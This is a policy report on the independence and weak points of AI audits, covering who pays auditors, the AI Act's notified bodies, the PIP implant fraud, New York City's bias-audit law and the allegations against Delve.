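Surveys of AI auditors provide opinions on these questions rather than measurements. In the best-known early survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and the researchers warned that their sample might not represent the profession. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, still regarded AI auditing as more of an aspiration than an established practice.

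"Who Audits the Auditors?" defines a third party more strictly than conformity assessment does. An auditor under contract to the audited company is a second party, and only an auditor with no contractual relationship to it is a third party. By that definition, most notified bodies and all commercial ISO certifiers would be second parties.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six main recommendations, including mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of key findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors. None of the six concerned who should choose or pay the auditor. Europe has since introduced clearer standards and ways to check assessors' competence, but little has changed in who chooses and pays them. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that in most third-party audits of algorithms today, the auditor is a separate organisation paid by the audited company.

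### Does the Gujarat result apply to AI?

The experiment worked partly because engineers could measure the same pollutant again. Some findings about AI are even easier to check, because a company can store an exact version of its program, while others depend on judgement. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors of algorithms often have restricted access to data and are unsure which measure of fairness suits the situation.

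The table applies this to the fictional helpline software.

| Assessor's finding | How someone could check it | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| It found 60% of angry customers in the test recordings | Run the same version on the same recordings | A mistake or a false report |
| It will find about 60% on new calls | Test it on new calls | Possibly chance |
| It logs every alert | Make test calls | A mistake or a false report |
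| Its training data are sufficiently representative | Review the data again | Possibly an honest disagreement |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Reconsider the evidence | Possibly an honest disagreement |

Even the second row needs careful interpretation, because two assessors who each test the software on a different random sample of 300 angry customers can easily get results up to eight percentage points apart by chance. If a second assessor got 54%, that would not show that the first had been lenient.

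The need for judgement may also make the conflict of interest worse. An AI assessor who accepts weak test data from a paying client can sincerely believe the decision was reasonable, whereas an environmental auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment showed that better incentives can overcome this for meter readings, but it did not test questions with no agreed answer.

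One argument against applying the result to Europe is that AI assessors are supervised more closely. National authorities oversee notified bodies, and accreditation bodies oversee accredited ISO certifiers. Notified bodies must follow the independence rules in Article 31 of the AI Act and tell each other about refusals. Well-known assessors also have a reputation to protect in their other business.

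These differences are real, but Gujarat also had certification and severe penalties on paper. It did not routinely check whether the reported results were true, and neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires such a check. An accreditation assessor who sits in on an audit sees how the auditor behaves when watched, whereas the repeat measurements in the Gujarat study were unannounced and took place after the auditor had left. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with few firms, but they cite recent US history as evidence that it isn't enough without oversight.

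The consequences of a bad report also differ. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, which gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up once the reports became reliable. A refusal under Annex VII keeps the helpline software off the market, so honest reports should give its provider a similar reason to fix the software, but the provider also has more reason to pressure its assessor. After a bad report, the hiring firm would lose only its ISO certificate and perhaps some customers.

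Changing who pays the auditor would not fix an audit that checks the wrong things. An independent auditor could still certify the hiring firm without a bias test. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites research on a similar problem in New York City, where mandatory audits of hiring software can comply with the law without fully assessing bias.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Current position for AI audits | Evidence |
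|---|---|---|
| An authority assigns the assessor | Only in special cases under the AI Act | Part of the Gujarat package |
| Companies pay into a common fund | Companies normally pay their assessor directly | Part of the Gujarat package |
| Someone repeats a sample of assessments | No routine requirement | Part of the package, with some separate support |
| Auditors rotate | The AI Act does not require it | Returning auditors report 4% fewer violations in supply chains |
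| Those responsible pay for harm | Notified bodies must have insurance or state cover | A theoretical model of AI vendors' liability |

**Assigning assessors** to companies prevents a company from replacing a strict one. This would help even if only two notified bodies could assess emotion recognition, because the helpline company could no longer threaten to move to the other one. But random assignment could produce a poor match, since the codes in Annex XIV describe an assessor's expertise only roughly. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, because each new auditor needs time to learn about the client.

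Paying assessors from a common fund would stop them from competing on price for a particular client. The fund would need rates that reflect the work involved, which varies much more between AI systems than between textile plants. A flat fee would overpay for reviews of simple systems and encourage superficial reviews of complex ones. ISO/IEC 42006 already limits how far accredited certifiers can cut their prices by setting minimum audit times. The AI Act sets no minimum time or fee for notified bodies.

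Paying auditors more would probably achieve little on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that without monitoring, auditors would keep the extra pay or pass some of it back to their clients. They tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. There is no basis for applying those figures to AI.

Repeat assessments are the most promising remedy where requirements are measurable, but they work less well when there are few certificates. Suppose a notified body issues 20 certificates a year, three of which it should have refused, and an authority re-examines four at random. The authority would have only about a 51% chance of picking at least one of the three. It could improve the odds by choosing the riskiest systems.

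Repeating AI assessments to check them would require another body with the right expertise, which may be a direct competitor of the original assessor. The colleges that checked auditors in Gujarat did not compete with them, because the colleges audited a different class of plants. On matters of judgement, bonuses for accuracy would also reward an assessor for agreeing with whoever repeats the assessment.

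**Rotating auditors** brings in someone who has not accepted the company's explanations. The supply-chain study supports changing the individual auditors, which a certification body can do without losing its files on the client. The evidence for changing the audit firm is weaker, because Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Frequent changes could also leave a provider with assessors who don't understand its system.

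Liability does not depend on an auditor finding the fault first. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that can meet visible requirements without doing much to reduce harm. Its customers have little reason to monitor the product if they can't easily switch to another. In the paper's example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing and 37% if customers are locked in and there are no independent audits. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The researchers chose the model's input values, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict its size.

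In the same model, making vendors pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it even when nobody can inspect their systems properly. Although this liability doesn't fall on the auditor, it could improve audits, because a vendor that expects to pay for harm has more reason to want an auditor that finds faults. Liability would work less well for rejected job applicants, who may never find out that a program treated them unfairly.

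A more modest option is for auditors to disclose their financial ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes rules for auditing developers of the most advanced AI, recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that other participants disclose any they hold. A complete ban on shareholding could exclude too many of the few available experts. The paper also argues that payment should not depend on the audit's result. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust an audit, but it leaves the company free to choose its auditor.

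### When the Commission entrusts the work

The 2026 amendment separates choosing the auditor from paying it for high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision. Under Article 75(1e), the Commission chooses the notified body for any outside assessment, but the provider still pays that body directly.

This should reduce the pressure to be lenient, since the notified body's next assignment of this kind would depend on the Commission rather than the provider. The Gujarat experiment can't show by how much, because it changed both the choice of auditor and the source of payment. The supply-chain study suggests that direct payment could still influence the findings. Article 75(1e) does not set the fee or prevent the provider from giving the same notified body other work that complies with Article 31.

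The amendment also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises (Article 75a(7)). The Office could check the notified body's results by asking these experts and auditors to repeat part of the assessment, and it can recover its costs from the provider if it finds a breach (Article 75a(1)). The European Union did not make such checks routine, so their effect on assessors will depend on how often the AI Office uses them.

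## Cases in which audits failed or told the public little

Three cases show different ways an audit can fail. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified the quality system of a company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. New York City ordered employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, but few did, and applicants could learn little from the results. In 2026 a whistleblower accused a software company of fabricating evidence for ISO certificates. These cases reveal weak points in audits, but all three drew attention because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often audits fail.

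### How a manufacturer deceived its notified body

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, needed a notified body's approval to sell breast implants in the EU. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, whose task was to audit its quality system. PIP listed an approved medical gel in its design file but filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

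PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before each audit because TÜV Rheinland always announced its visits. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and in that time never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) dates the discovery of the silicone to 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

An audit of procedures is poorly suited to catching this kind of fraud, because PIP's documents described a sound product that the company often wasn't making. To notice this, an auditor would have had to cut open an implant or compare the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

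### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after PIP's fraud was discovered. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that unannounced audits, product tests and an adequate review of business records could have detected it.

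Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the European Court of Justice what the medical device directive required. In February 2017 the European Court of Justice (2017) ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the court confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect end users. The court left national courts to decide whether end users can claim damages from notified bodies.

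This rule requires a notified body to investigate once it sees a warning sign, but a body that visits only by appointment will see fewer of them. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment left uncertainty about unannounced audits, which the Commission had recommended in 2013.

French and German courts disagreed on liability. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. German courts had rejected such claims, according to the National Law Review. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, but France's highest court annulled that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal again found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in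 June 2017, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that patients can in principle claim damages from a notified body.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) expected uncertainty about when notified bodies are liable, because national courts apply different rules on fault. The AI Act does not remove this uncertainty, because its insurance rule for notified bodies doesn't specify when they must compensate people harmed by a certified system. Whether a bank customer has a claim against the fictional laboratory that certified the helpline software could therefore depend on the country.

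*Schmitt* concerned older medical device law, not the AI Act. But Annex VII of the Act also requires the notified body to monitor after approval, so a court could well infer the same duty to act on warning signs. However, the notified body might not learn of those signs, because Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority and to cooperate with the notified body only where relevant.

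### Which of the new safeguards Annex VII contains

The EU replaced the medical device directive with a regulation in 2017. Several of the regulation's surveillance rules address what went wrong at PIP, but Annex VII of the AI Act contains few of these rules.

| Safeguard | Medical device regulation, as adopted in 2017 | Annex VII of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits after approval | At least every 12 months | Yes, but with no set interval |
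| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Not required |
| Tests of the product during surveillance | Required as part of unannounced audits | Allowed but not required |
| Check that purchased materials match finished products | Where appropriate, for the highest-risk devices | No equivalent |
| Change of lead auditor | As a general rule, after three years in a row | Not required |

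The gaps mainly affect biometric systems, since AI in medical devices goes through the medical device procedure with its stricter rules.

PIP's trick would be easy to imitate with software. The helpline company could submit a carefully tested model to the laboratory and sell the bank a cheaper one. The swap would also be easier to catch, because the laboratory could obtain the bank's copy and compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with that of the certified version. If the software ran on the company's own servers, the bank would have no copy to compare, but the laboratory could send test calls through the bank's account without telling the company. Annex VII already permits notified bodies to run such tests.

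ISO/IEC 42001 audits are open to the same deception, since auditors mostly examine the client's own records and never have to arrive unannounced.

The PIP case was a single deliberate fraud, so it can't show how common unsafe certified products are. It is also weak evidence of how well auditors catch honest mistakes, such as unrepresentative training data, which a company has less reason to hide and may not know about.

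### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has allowed employers in the city to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule). But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

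New York's law requires outside audits of AI products, and in that respect it is stricter than the AI Act, which lets the fictional hiring firm assess its own ranking program. Because the law also makes the results public, it offers a rare chance to see how such requirements work in practice. Researchers have found three faults: employers decide whether the law covers them, the required metric is narrow, and enforcement has been weak.

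### Employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in late 2023. The students acted as job seekers would but did not submit applications.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
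| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These counts include reports the researchers found by emailing the employers. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can buy the same ranking program and reach different conclusions about whether the rules apply, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, consider itself exempt, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell compliance from non-compliance.

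Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One reported that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law had some effect even where no audit appeared. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates and may not represent shops or warehouses.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law. Those who had followed its drafting said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool.

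Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on a tool's purpose, as the AI Act largely does. Providers that claim the Act's exemption for minor tasks must register their systems, which gives authorities a list to check. Authorities have no such list of providers that wrongly believe the Act doesn't cover their software at all.

### What the metric leaves out

The required audit covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age or disability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the law also doesn't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

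For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which is the lower share divided by the higher, is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 75 men and 25 women, the selection rates are 7.5% and 2.5%, and the ratio is 0.33. The published audit would not show this disparity.

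Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 bias audits published by early November 2024. They found further problems with the underlying data:

- **Missing information.** In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown.
- **Pooled data.** Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit.
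- **Artificial data.** About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function.

Missing demographic data can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8, but the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 27% and the ratio to 0.53. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

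The published ratios look much better. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, but this figure counts audits rather than ratios, so an audit with 20 ratios is included even if only one is low.

The published audits may also be the favourable ones. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. People in the industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. An employer has reason to keep such a result private, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit that might cost more than the city's fine. Nobody has measured how many audits remain unpublished.

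Auditors can also make a tool look better through their choice of data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick records that gave "stellar results", but said they would never do this. Others said that some auditors guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split.

The AI Act avoids some of these problems. A notified body can demand further tests and is not limited to one metric. It also has better access to data, because the Act places the audit duty on the provider, which usually has the data or can arrange access. Local Law 144 places that duty on employers, whose auditors have to persuade the software vendor to release data.

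However, New York's fixed metric makes audits comparable, an advantage the AI Act lacks. Gerchick and colleagues could compare audits from 11 auditors because all of them had to report the same ratios. A public database of AI Act certificates will not allow such comparisons if every provider chooses its own metric. A law could require a few standard figures and let assessors ask for more.

New York's experience is a weaker guide to the quality of European assessors. The city doesn't accredit auditors, and Groves and colleagues found little agreement on who counted as one. Early on, some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. The independence rules for notified bodies and accredited ISO certifiers prohibit this.

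### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement.)

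The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers published the results. The department could have consulted the city's technology office but largely hadn't. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

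The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because few people complain about a tool they don't know an employer used, and the department's own review had missed most of the potential violations. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without relying on them.

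The department's approach may have changed since. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that it had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

Europe could repeat this failure in recruitment, where no outside assessor will examine the ranking program before it is sold. An authority that reads only the documents could miss as much as New York's department did, unless it has technical staff and uses them. Slow enforcement matters less for systems that need a notified body's certificate, though an authority might still fail to notice a system sold without one.

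None of these studies measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. The published audits cannot show whether it did, because employers choose whether to publish and nobody has comparable figures for human recruiters.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in San Francisco in 2023, sells software that automates the paperwork for security and privacy certificates. In March 2026, the security research firm IANS reported in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence. The accusation covers ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for information security and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a service company's controls. Delve also allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS presents these claims as allegations, not established facts.

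Delve said on 4 April that ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier, according to a news report that Infinity Compliance reproduces. Delve has since parted ways with its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, though this does not prove the accusations.

The same kind of fraud would be possible under ISO/IEC 42001, though they do not concern that standard, because much of the evidence consists of policies, risk assessments and minutes that software can write. If a compliance tool produced minutes of a meeting that never took place, in which the hiring firm's managers discussed the ranking program's risks, an auditor who only read the minutes would find the requirement met. An auditor who asked two of the managers separately what they had decided would probably discover the truth.

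The rules for ISO audits already require such interviews, so if the accusations are true, the main fault would be that the auditors ignored the rules. The case would be evidence against accreditation only if the audit firms were accredited for the work. IANS warns that companies that rely on flawed certificates may be liable themselves.
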